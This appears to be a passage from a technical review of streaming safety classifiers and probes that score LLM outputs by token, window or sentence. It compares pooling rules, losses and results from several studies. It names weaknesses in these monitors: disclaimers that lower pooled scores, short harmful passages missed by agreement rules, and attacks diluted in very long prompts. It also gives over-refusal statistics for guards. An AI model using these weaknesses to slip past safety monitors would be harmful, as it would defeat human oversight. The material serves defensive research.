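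If 2% of sentences are harmful and each response has 40 sentences, a harmless sentence has a 55% chance of appearing in a response labeled "harmful", compared with 100% for a harmful sentence. The classifier can learn from that difference. With 500 sentences per response, the difference almost disappears: the chance for a harmless sentence rises above 99.99% because nearly every response contains a harmful sentence.

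This reasoning also suggests that a classifier trained in this crude way could rank sentences correctly even though half of its harmless examples have the wrong label. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* reports that ordinary supervised methods ranked both instances and bags effectively, in theory and on 55 datasets. By contrast, Dietterich and colleagues found that algorithms that ignored the multiple-instance problem did very poorly at predicting which molecules smell of musk. The results may differ because Dietterich and colleagues measured correct predictions, which depend on the threshold as well as the ranking.

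Sentences in a response are not independent, since they share a subject and often a purpose. Sabato and Tishby therefore allow any dependence between instances, and ask how many labelled bags a classifier needs in order to label new bags well. Their answer uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The amount of training data needed grows roughly in proportion to it. If the VC dimension is *d* for single instances, then for bags of up to *r* instances it is at most

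max{16, 2d · log₂(2er)}

The bound is about 18*d* for 100-token responses and about 31*d* for 10,000-token responses, so making responses a hundred times as long raises it by only 73%.

The bound applies only to labelling whole responses, and Sabato and Tishby state that labels for bags don't in general allow accurate labels for instances. The bound also doesn't cover computation time. Sabato and Tishby give a method whose running time grows polynomially with bag size, provided that an efficient learner for single instances can tolerate one-sided errors. For some families of classifiers, including the boxes that Dietterich and colleagues used, an earlier result makes it very unlikely that any algorithm is efficient in both bag size and number of features.

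### Models that break the definition

Many newer models don't pool scores at all. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, pool the vectors that represent the instances, then classify the result. If **h**ₖ is the vector for instance *k*, the pooled vector is

**z** = Σ aₖ**h**ₖ, with aₖ = exp(**w**·tanh(V**h**ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(**w**·tanh(V**h**ⱼ))

Training sets the vector **w** and the matrix *V*. A gated version multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1, which lets the network represent more complex patterns.

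This design doesn't rely on a possibly weak classifier for single instances, but it also doesn't score each sentence. Ilse and colleagues suggest using the attention weights *a*ₖ to find the instances responsible for a positive label. But the weights always add up to 1, so some sentence has the largest weight even in a harmless response. A large weight shows that a sentence influenced the verdict, but the influence may have been towards "harmless".

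Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether such models follow the definition of a positive bag. In their synthetic training data, every negative bag contained a conspicuous marker and no positive bag did. Each positive bag contained one to four positive instances, which were slightly harder to recognise. A model could therefore get every training label right by detecting either a positive instance or the absence of the marker. In the test data, the marker appeared in the positive bags instead.

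Raff and Holt measured AUC, the chance that a random positive bag gets a higher score than a random negative one. Four popular designs, including the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test because they had learned to treat a missing marker as evidence for a positive label. Raff and Holt also count a fifth design as a failure, but its AUC was close to 0.5 even in training, so it had learned neither this rule nor the correct one.

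An older network that takes the maximum of the instance scores and CausalMIL, a recent model built around the definition, both had a test AUC of 1.000. A classifier trained by giving each instance its bag's label reached 0.998, although only 77% of its classifications were correct. That fits the idea that crude training can produce a good ranking but a bad threshold.

A safety classifier could learn a similar shortcut from disclaimers. If most harmless medical answers in the training data end with advice to see a doctor, and harmful ones don't, the classifier may treat that advice as evidence of safety. A harmful answer that includes it could then pass. An extra sentence can lower the pooled score under mean, linear softmax or attention pooling, but not under maximum or noisy-OR pooling of separately scored sentences. If the classifier reads the whole prefix when scoring each sentence, a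 disclaimer can lower even the maximum, because it can change the scores of later sentences.

The test was designed to make models likely to learn the wrong rule, so it doesn't measure how often they learn such a rule from real data. It is also sometimes legitimate for a safety classifier to use evidence of harmlessness. For example, a title that identifies a text as a police training manual should be able to lower the score of a later paragraph.

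### A loss that spares harmless openings

Cunningham and colleagues train their token-level probe on labels for whole exchanges. The obvious method, which compares every token's prediction with the exchange's label and averages the losses, trains the probe to estimate whether an exchange will turn harmful, but the system has to detect whether it already has. For example, if two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, the probe learns to output 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half of the continuations are harmful.

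Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. The probe first computes a logit for each token, *z*ₜ = W·ψₜ + b, where ψₜ holds the model's activations at token *t*. Training then replaces this with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4, the sixteenth needs a logit of +60 to bring the average to zero, so a single odd token is very unlikely to cause an alarm. The same averaging makes very short harmful passages harder to detect. If a harmful passage is eight tokens long and the eight tokens before it have logits of −4, its logits must average +4 for the smoothed logit to reach zero.

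The second change is to weight the loss at each token:

L = Σₜ wₜ·ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

ℓₜ is the cross-entropy loss between the exchange's label and the prediction at token *t*, and τ is a constant that Cunningham and colleagues set to 1. A very small τ puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, much like taking the maximum, while a very large τ weights all positions equally, as the obvious method does.

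Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 positions in a harmless opening, with smoothed logits of −4, and 10 in a harmful passage, with smoothed logits of +2. The probe is right at every position, but with equal weights the loss is still 3.63, almost all of it from the opening. With softmax weights, the opening gets 2% of the weight and the loss drops to 0.21, so training would do little to change the probe's correct predictions there.

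The weights depend on the logits, and differentiating through them strengthens the effect. The gradient of the loss at token *t* is

∂L/∂z̄ₜ = wₜ·[ℓₜ′ + (ℓₜ − L)/τ]

where ℓₜ′ is the ordinary gradient. For the opening, the bracket is −0.98 + 3.81 = 2.82, so a training step lowers these logits further even though the label is "harmful". For the harmful passage, the bracket is −0.20, so the step raises them. Linear softmax also raises high scores and lowers low ones in a harmful text.

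In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If one of 100 positions has a smoothed logit of +2 and the others have −4, the loss is 1.71 with softmax weights and 0.04 with equal weights. The heavy penalty suits a streaming system, in which one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each change on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To make the comparison fair, they set every probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of harmful responses that the probe missed, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4% in the version that used activations from every layer.

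Recall was highest with a smoothing window of around 16 tokens and lower with no smoothing or much longer windows. Scan theory predicts such a peak, though a 16-token window may not suit data with longer or shorter harmful passages. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss based on the highest score so far, which sends gradient through only one position, and a version that introduced this rule gradually. Both gave lower recall than the weighted loss.

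These results show that the probe stops harmful exchanges, but not that it finds the harmful passage, because an alarm anywhere in the exchange counted as a success. The testers also asked for detailed answers, many of which probably contained long harmful stretches, so the 1.4% may not hold for a single harmful sentence in a long report. Once trained, the probe uses a slightly different average, which gives older tokens gradually less weight and requires storing only one number.

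### Assuming that harm persists

Another way to fill in missing token labels is to assume a pattern in when harm appears. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a harmful response starts out harmless, turns harmful at some point and stays harmful. Its classifier reads the protected model's activations and keeps a running memory of the evidence. Learned gates control how much each new token changes that memory. The classifier has about 20 million trainable parameters and adds less than half a millisecond per token.

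Kelp's training loss has three parts:

- The first ten tokens of every response should be harmless, and the last ten should match the response's label.
- The score should change as little as possible between neighbouring tokens.
- The harm score should not fall. (The printed formula penalises rises, which is probably a sign error.)

None of these parts identifies where the harm begins. If a score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 without ever falling, its changes add up to 0.90 whether it jumps at token 20 or climbs slowly until token 400. Kelp therefore has to learn to locate the onset from differences between activations in harmful and harmless responses.

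Li and colleagues started with a simple probe and added the memory, the new loss, or both. They tested these versions on prompts from the WildGuard and S-Eval datasets. They measured F1 in two ways, first using only the last token's score and then applying the OR rule across all tokens.

| Version | WildGuard, last token | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, last token | S-Eval, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
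| Simple probe | 24.1% | 49.8% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
| With memory | 84.3% | 50.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| With the new loss | 66.7% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| With both | 84.6% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

On WildGuard, adding the new loss to the version with memory barely changed the last-token result but raised the any-token result by 32 points. Without the loss, that version already classified complete responses well, but its scores partway through a response were too unreliable for streaming. Li and colleagues credit the loss with the largest gains in streaming, but without the memory it lowered the any-token result on WildGuard, so the large gain came from combining the two. On S-Eval, the memory alone helped more than the loss alone.

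Assuming that harm persists to the end of a response suits a system that stops at the first alarm, since nothing after the alarm reaches the user. It is less well suited to finding a passage in a finished text. If a harmful paragraph ends halfway through a response, Kelp still labels the last ten tokens as harmful in training, although they are harmless, and its score should stay high to the end. If a response is harmful from its first sentence, Kelp makes the opposite error and labels the first ten tokens as harmless.

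### Gated attention over tokens

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, apply attention pooling to models that take both images and text. Their classifier, OutGuard, treats an output as a bag and its token activations as instances. It pools the activations with the gated attention of Ilse and colleagues and passes the result to a linear layer. One additional loss term concentrates the attention on a few tokens, and another makes the activations at the most-attended tokens similar to one another and different from the rest.

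OutGuard trains one such classifier for every layer of the protected model, keeps those that score above 0.9 on a validation set and takes a majority vote. These are its results with two protected models:

| Test data | Misses, LLaVA | False alarms, LLaVA | Misses, Qwen | False alarms, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Other sources | 2.1% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
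| Harmless requests that look harmful | – | 58.4% | – | 63.2% |

OutGuard flagged more than half of the harmless requests in the last row, and every guard that Li and Zhan compared it with flagged more. False alarms also roughly tripled or quadrupled on outputs from new sources, so the classifiers had probably learned features of the training sources as well as features of harm.

When Li and Zhan removed the gate or either extra loss term, no layer reached the required 0.9, so they recorded the worst possible result. Each part therefore helped some layers pass the cutoff, but the test doesn't show how much worse the classifiers became without it, because a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would be recorded the same way. They also tested only whole outputs, so it remains unknown whether the most-attended tokens are the harmful ones.

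The formula for the weights suggests a weakness on long texts. The tanh terms bound the attention scores, so in a long enough text the harmless tokens together receive most of the weight, as they do inside a guard model.

### When one harmful part is not enough

Li and Zhan describe an output as harmful when "a sufficient number" of its tokens signal harm, which departs from the rule that one is enough. However, they use a weighted average, which doesn't count how many tokens signal harm.

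Sometimes only a combination is harmful, such as the name and address in the profile of Mara Voss. A classifier that scores each sentence alone and takes the maximum can't learn this. It must give low scores to sentences with only a name or only an address, since both kinds also appear in harmless responses, so the maximum stays low even when a response contains both. Scoring each sentence together with the text before it avoids the problem.

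Raff and Holt describe a more general rule that covers such cases: a bag is positive only if it contains at least a set number of each of several kinds of instance. They built two tests in which a positive bag had to contain two different kinds. The network that takes the maximum, which had passed the test with the marker, had an AUC of 0.000 on one and 0.496 on the other. The attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues reached 1.000 on one but 0.477 on the other. None of the fourteen models exceeded 0.9 on all three tests, though none had been designed for combinations.

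Sabato and Tishby's bound on training data still holds for such rules if the developer knows the rule in advance. A developer can turn any rule made of "and" and "or" into a formula for scores by replacing "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. The rule "at least two harmful sentences" then becomes the second-highest score, which is 0.4 in the five-sentence example.

They also cover a family of rules between the mean and the maximum. For scores between 0 and 1, it amounts to

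y = ((1/n) · Σ yᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the mean, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. If one sentence in 500 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the pooled score is 0.002 for *p* = 1, 0.21 for *p* = 4 and 0.73 for *p* = 20. A larger *p* therefore dilutes a high score less, but gives a single mistaken score more influence.

Requiring two positive units reduces false alarms but makes the classifier more likely to miss short passages. With 100 independent windows and a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, this requirement lowers the false-alarm rate per text from 63% to 26%. The classifier would then miss a harmful passage that lies entirely within one window, unless another window raised a false alarm. Half-overlapping windows help only if two of them each contain enough of the passage to reach the threshold.

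## Which ways of pooling token scores work on very long inputs?

On prompts of about 900,000 tokens, probes trained on short text missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts when they averaged the scores in each short run of neighbouring tokens and used the highest average. Averaging all the scores missed nearly every attack. Using the highest single-token scores caught almost every attack but could also flag most harmless prompts. This evidence comes mainly from one study, and on short texts the ranking is nearly reversed.

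### Short texts favour broad averages

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on texts of at most 4,000 tokens. Their probes are designed to detect "high-stakes" interactions, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to significant harm, intended or not. The best rules were the mean, attention pooling, and an average that weights each token by its own score, all of which use every token. The maximum and the maximum of rolling 40-token means generally did worse. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

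At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. The paper therefore presents probes as the first stage of a cascade.

Some of the attention probe's mistakes on short prompts look like dilution. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. In another prompt, the probe rated the word "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes. If a few harmless words can cause these mistakes, dilution should be much worse in a million tokens of code.

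### From short prompts to 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect cyberattack prompts. The probes classify prompts rather than outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful passages in long answers. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts.

The researchers made long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories on related subjects. The harmless prompts contain ordinary coding requests and average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

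Each probe has a single threshold, chosen on short prompts. In the main comparison, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts the same as ten percentage points of misses, or fifty in a stricter version.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Missed, stricter threshold | Flagged, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
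| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.9% | 23.4% |
| Maximum of rolling attention means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | – | – |

The test used 812 harmless long prompts. The miss rates in all but the last row are consistent with a set of 231 attacks, so the difference between 1.7% and 3.0% is only three prompts.

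### Why the errors fall where they do

Taking the mean of the token scores fails on very long inputs because the other tokens dilute a short harmful request. If each token of a 100-token request scores 10 points higher than the surrounding code, the request raises the average over 900,000 tokens by only about 0.001. The same probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks.

Attention pooling spreads its weight across tokens the same way the attention inside a guard model does. For 100 tokens to hold half the weight, their attention scores must be 2.2 points higher than those of the other tokens if there are 900 others, and 9.1 points higher if there are 900,000. Training on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap.

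The formula for updating an attention probe token by token shows the same weakness. If *A*ₙ is the weighted average after *n* tokens, and the next token has value *v* and attention score *s*, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(v − Aₙ), with β = eˢ/Zₙ₊₁

where *Z*ₙ₊₁ is the sum of eˢ over all tokens so far. That sum only grows, so a token with a given attention score moves the average less and less as the text gets longer.

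In Kramár and colleagues' tests on long inputs, the attention probe missed 203 of the 231 attacks and flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts. This contradicts their claim, made when introducing MultiMax, that attention probes over-trigger on long inputs. They also present MultiMax as a fix for dilution, which fits the results better.

The exponential moving average gives the newest token half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last three tokens carry seven eighths of the weight. The probe keeps the highest value the average reaches. Filler therefore can't dilute a harmful request, but any three consecutive odd tokens among 900,000 can cause a false alarm. Training makes this worse because the probe learns its token scores under the mean, which lets low scores elsewhere offset a high one. The probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security,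 so input length is not the only cause of its false alarms.

A MultiMax probe has several heads. Each head scores every token with its own learned vector and keeps the highest score, and the probe adds up these maxima. *Speculative Probing* (2026) explains that one salient token can trigger a head however many irrelevant tokens surround it. But the heads can take their maxima from different places, so a harmless prompt can get a high total from twenty unrelated lines of code.

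A rough calculation shows how length alone raises that total. If a head's scores on harmless tokens were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 3.2 in a 1,000-token prompt and 4.8 in a 900,000-token prompt. The longer prompt would therefore add 1.6 points per head, or 32 points across 20 heads. Real scores must rise less, since the 10-head version flagged only 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Some of the difference between 10 and 20 heads may also be chance. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on their validation prompts, and the results for MultiMax pooling varied widely between starts.

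One pooling method, the maximum of rolling attention means, takes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. A token's weight depends only on the tokens in its window, so text outside the window can't dilute its score. A stray token can still cause a false alarm, but only if it has both a high score and enough weight to dominate its window. The probe using this method flagged ten harmless prompts, or about one for every 73 million tokens of harmless text.

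Its low miss rate also suggests that mean and attention pooling cause most of the other probes' misses, because Gemini's activations still contained enough information to recognise an attack among 900,000 tokens of code.

### Training on long prompts

The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of attacks, so attention pooling can work on such prompts if the training data is long enough. But training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. A company could probably afford that for one probe, but it is harder to afford when each design needs 100 training runs.

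This probe's percentages aren't consistent with a test set of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, so it was probably tested on a different set. Its training prompts may also have been built the same way as the test prompts, which would give it an advantage over probes that were not trained on long text.

The pooling rule used in training matters even when the final rule is the same. Kramár and colleagues applied MultiMax pooling to probes that they had trained in three ways:

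| Pooling rule in training | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention means | 1.7% | 1.8% |

A likely reason is that attention training can leave high values on harmless tokens that receive little attention weight, and MultiMax selects those values. Training with maxima or short windows penalises those high values directly.

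An automated search also produced a design that uses maxima. The researchers gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe that combines the highest and lowest values across all tokens. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The researchers trained its weights on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to choose between designs.

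### How the weighted error hides long attacks

Kramár and colleagues use the same weighted error to choose thresholds and to rank the finished probes. On the test sets, it works out as

E = (5M + 2H + 50F)/57

*M* is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. *F* is the average false-alarm rate over two sets of ordinary prompts, one short and one long. *H* is the average false-alarm rate over two sets of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. *F* has a high weight because attacks are rare in ordinary use.

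A developer who looked only at the weighted error, *E*, could deploy a probe that misses most long attacks, because missing all of them would add only 1.75 percentage points to *E*, compared with 44 for flagging every harmless long prompt. The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, yet its *E* is only 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for rolling attention means. With the stricter weighting, in which 5*M* becomes *M*, it misses 92% and still ties for third among fifteen classifiers.

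The researchers began with the stricter weighting but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. The thresholds came from short prompts alone, so neither weighting shows how well a probe could do with a threshold suited to long prompts. Each probe's errors in the comparison therefore depend on both how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts and where its threshold falls.

Most probes were tested at two thresholds, which helps separate these effects. The stricter threshold cut the 20-head MultiMax probe's false alarms from 82.1% to 23.4% and lowered its recall by less than one point, so its ordinary threshold was much too low for long prompts. Probes that use rolling attention means still look better than the alternatives. At the ordinary threshold, they had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either the moving average or the 10-head MultiMax probe had at the stricter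 one. This comparison isn't exact, because a different weighting can also select a different training run.

Prompted language models also missed long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of them and flagged 0.7% of harmless long prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% and flagged 0.2%. The rolling probe caught more long attacks than either model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running Flash.

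### Applying the rules to outputs

The maximum of rolling means suits streaming, because the probe needs to store only the latest ten tokens' scores and weights, along with the highest average so far. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) measured the processing time of probes that look for false statements in long answers. Once the answer was complete, a probe with a running maximum took less than a millisecond to finish, while a detector that stores the activations for every token took up to 1.3 seconds.

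*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through the reasoning that models write before they answer. Single-token scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running average was smooth but responded less and less as the text grew. A running maximum was also stable, and it could still respond to new evidence. It keeps the highest value of each activation and computes the score from those values, so the score can fall as well as rise.

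Another option is to replace pooling with a running memory, as Kelp does. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses one with about 350,000 trainable parameters on conversations of up to 221,184 tokens.

### Requiring several windows to agree

Pooling rules based on a maximum are prone to false alarms over isolated words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a novelist who asks for names for fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with the smoothed loss of Cunningham and colleagues flagged the request.

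He and colleagues kept that probe's 16-token rolling average but changed the training. Their loss uses the average of the eight highest windows, so a text can't get a high score from one window alone. They also add a penalty for uneven scores:

V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here z̄ₜ is the score of the window ending at token *t*, *p*ₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the score, and μ is the weighted mean. The penalty is large when a few windows stand out from the rest. It applies only to harmless texts, because a harmful text may contain evidence in several places. Applying it to harmful texts as well made the results worse.

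With false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the new method's recall was 35.55% higher in relative terms than that of strong streaming probes. For example, a gain of this size would raise recall from 50% to about 68%.

Most of the improvement on biology texts came from the eight-window average. He et al. measured the area under the recall curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-window average raised this score from 65.4% to 78.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2%. On chemistry texts, both changes together raised it only from 78.9% to 81.7%, and repeated runs varied by one to three points.

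The rolling attention probe from the Gemini study scored 56.5% on the biology texts, below the smoothed probe. A pooling rule that does well on attacks hidden in code can therefore do badly on conversations full of technical terms.

### Which short passages could it miss?

The agreement requirement doesn't ensure that evidence comes from separate parts of a text. A new 16-token window ends at every token, so eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens. A single extreme token falls inside sixteen windows and can raise all eight of the highest scores. Some of the method's benefit may come from training on more windows at a time.

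After training, the probe smooths the 16-token average a second time, with 10% of the weight on the newest value, instead of averaging the eight highest windows. If harmful tokens score +4 and harmless ones −4, this raises the number of harmful tokens needed to reach a threshold of 0 from 8 to 12. A password, a short address or a single command could be too short to reach it.

A stricter version that required eight non-overlapping windows would miss much more, because a passage would need 128 tokens, about a paragraph, to fill them all. Even with overlapping windows, averaging the 16 highest scores worked less well than averaging the highest eight, which He and colleagues attribute to weak or irrelevant windows diluting the evidence.

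The method was less successful on texts of about 300 tokens. He and colleagues tested their probe on the six test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, where it trailed the best alternative probe by up to 1.4 points on average. On one set of medical notes, it scored 79.9%, compared with 90.3% for attention pooling. They attribute the gap to short texts and loosely defined labels. But these sets also differ from the weapons-related ones in subject, so we can't tell from this comparison how much length matters. High stakes may be a property of the whole text more often than a request for weapons is, which would favour broad averages at any length.

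The weapons-related texts average about 3,000 tokens, which is far shorter than Gemini's long prompts. On much longer texts, the average of the eight highest window scores would probably rise with length almost as much as the maximum does, so a threshold set on short texts could again cause many false alarms. He and colleagues report that their probe already does worse in long expert conversations full of technical terms. The probe also flagged players asking for advice on Plague Inc., a game whose aim is to spread a disease.

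## Is the sentence a better unit than the token or the whole response?

Checking at the end of each sentence makes sense when a user is already reading the answer, but published tests don't show that the sentence is a better unit than the token. Most of the measured gain seems to come from training guards on unfinished responses, which developers can do with either unit.

With a guard that judges only finished responses, the user has either read the harmful passage before the verdict or waited for the whole answer. A token-level guard can stop the answer at any word, but it has to judge text before its meaning is clear. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A token-level guard can flag a response that would have stayed harmless, or correctly flag a harmful one after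 the user has seen the harm.

### Waiting for more than one token

Training Qwen3Guard-Stream, Qwen Team's token-level guard, required labels that show where harm begins in an unsafe response. A language model writes several continuations from each prefix of the response, and the response-level version of Qwen3Guard judges them. The onset is the earliest prefix from which most continuations are unsafe, if another language model confirms it. In use, the guard raises an alarm only after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe.

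*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Streaming Content Monitor, which also scores every token but stops the response once *k* tokens in total have scored above a threshold. The researchers trained it on FineHarm, their collection of 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model labelled each sentence, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful.

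As *k* increased, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. About 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful, so these figures imply that false alarms fell from roughly 15% of harmless responses to 1.5%. The researchers used *k* = 4 for their main results. At that setting, the largest version had a recall of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

Waiting for several harmful tokens before flagging a response appears to have little downside on FineHarm, because its harmful responses average about 416 words and a third of those words are labeled harmful. A guard that requires four harmful tokens has more than a hundred to detect in an average harmful response. But if the only harmful content in a long report is a three-token password, the same guard can't flag the report unless it also mislabels a harmless token.

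The count also never resets, so errors add up over a long response. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently of the others. A harmless 400-token response reaches four errors less than 0.1% of the time, but a 4,000-token response does so 57% of the time. Under the rule of two in a row, the 4,000-token response would raise a false alarm only about 0.4% of the time, though the real figure would be higher because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to cluster.

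### Checking at each sentence boundary

SentGuard, the guard that Yu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, waits for punctuation instead. It checks each prefix while the main model writes the next sentence into the buffer.

To train SentGuard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 full and partial conversations. In each unsafe response, they located the sentence where harm first appears. They labelled up to two prefixes ending before that sentence as safe, and labelled up to three prefixes ending just after the onset, along with the full response, as unsafe. From each safe response, they took one early prefix and the full text. The training data therefore included many examples of text that had not yet become harmful.

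Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point in the text. The false-alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the benchmarks.

The "sentences" are short because the program that splits the text cuts at commas as well as full stops. In the researchers' timing test, an average response of 160 tokens had 16 pieces, so two of these "sentences" contain about 20 tokens, which is often less than one ordinary sentence.

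The benchmark responses are also short, with average lengths of roughly 90 to 470 tokens, calculated from the share of tokens SentGuard read before its first alarm and the number it saved. These results therefore don't show whether a guard that rereads the whole prefix can still recognise one harmful sentence after several thousand harmless words.

### The effect of training

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with other guards by giving each of them the same growing prefixes:

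| Guard | WildGuardTest: detected within two sentences | WildGuardTest: safe responses flagged | StreamSafe: detected within two sentences | StreamSafe: safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 4.5% | 89.8% | about 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 52.8% | 4.0% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 71.5% | 7.9% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 71.5% | 11.0% | 61.5% | 45.2% |
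| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.0% | 14.8% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 41.9% | 7.7% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 39.4% | 16.3% | 31.1% | 7.4% |

Three response-level guards flagged between 45% and 59% of the safe responses in StreamSafe. Many of these responses answer potentially harmful queries, because the researchers collected safe and unsafe answers to similar requests. After ten tokens of an answer, a guard has little to classify except the query.

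Because every guard in the table checked the text at sentence boundaries, the comparison can't show that sentences beat tokens. The differences come from the guards' training, their thresholds and their definitions of harm. SentGuard also had an advantage on StreamSafe, where the training and test conversations come from the same sources. That advantage doesn't explain its overall result, because on the other four benchmarks it still detected 90.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 8.1% of safe ones.

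Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SentGuard on full responses only. On WildGuardTest, it detected 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the version also trained on prefixes. On StreamSafe, the figures were 66.9% and 89.8%. They argue that training on prefixes does more than shift the threshold, because the gains persist at later prefixes. But a lower threshold could also raise detection at later prefixes, and they don't report false alarms for the version trained only on full responses.

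Li and colleagues' experiment fills part of that gap. They trained ordinary classifiers on full FineHarm responses, then ran them on the text up to each token. The Qwen2.5-7B version falsely flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it judged finished text and 36.8% when it judged prefixes, even though it raised an alarm only after it had judged ten tokens harmful. The Streaming Content Monitor, which used the same base model but was trained with token labels, falsely flagged 2.3%. Training suited to partial text therefore helped a great deal at the token level too.

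None of these studies tests the unit directly, which would mean training one model on one set of labels, checking its output at every token, every sentence or only at the end, and comparing recall at equal false-alarm rates. The two kinds of Qwen3Guard come closest, since they have the same developer and sizes, but their training differs.

*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) tested response-level and token-level versions of its 8B guard on eight sets of responses. The average F1 was 86.6% for the response-level version and 83.0% for the token-level version. But the token-level version wrongly flagged 0.45% of harmless responses to harmful-sounding requests, compared with 1.63% for the response-level version. Some of the difference in F1 may therefore come from the token-level version having a higher threshold for flagging.

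Smaller guards, however, can over-refuse more when they judge token by token. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a token-level guard that might stop a sentence about overdose prevention at the word "overdose". On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the 0.6B token-level Qwen3Guard had an average over-refusal rate of 28.4%, compared with 17.1% for the response-level version of the same size. The 8B token-level guard had a rate of only 11.4%, so a larger model can make up for judging unfinished text.

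Wang and colleagues reduced the small guard's over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2% by adding a second check. When the guard labels a token unsafe, the same model, with an added set of weights, predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the whole text and gives another verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

Giving a classifier memory of earlier tokens can also stabilize token scores, without using longer units. Alibaba AAIG tested this with PGuard, a probe with optional memory. With one kind of memory, about 93% of the responses PGuard flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens scoring above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% without memory. A steady score can still be wrong, but it is less likely to depend on one odd word.

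### When early detection means judging the query

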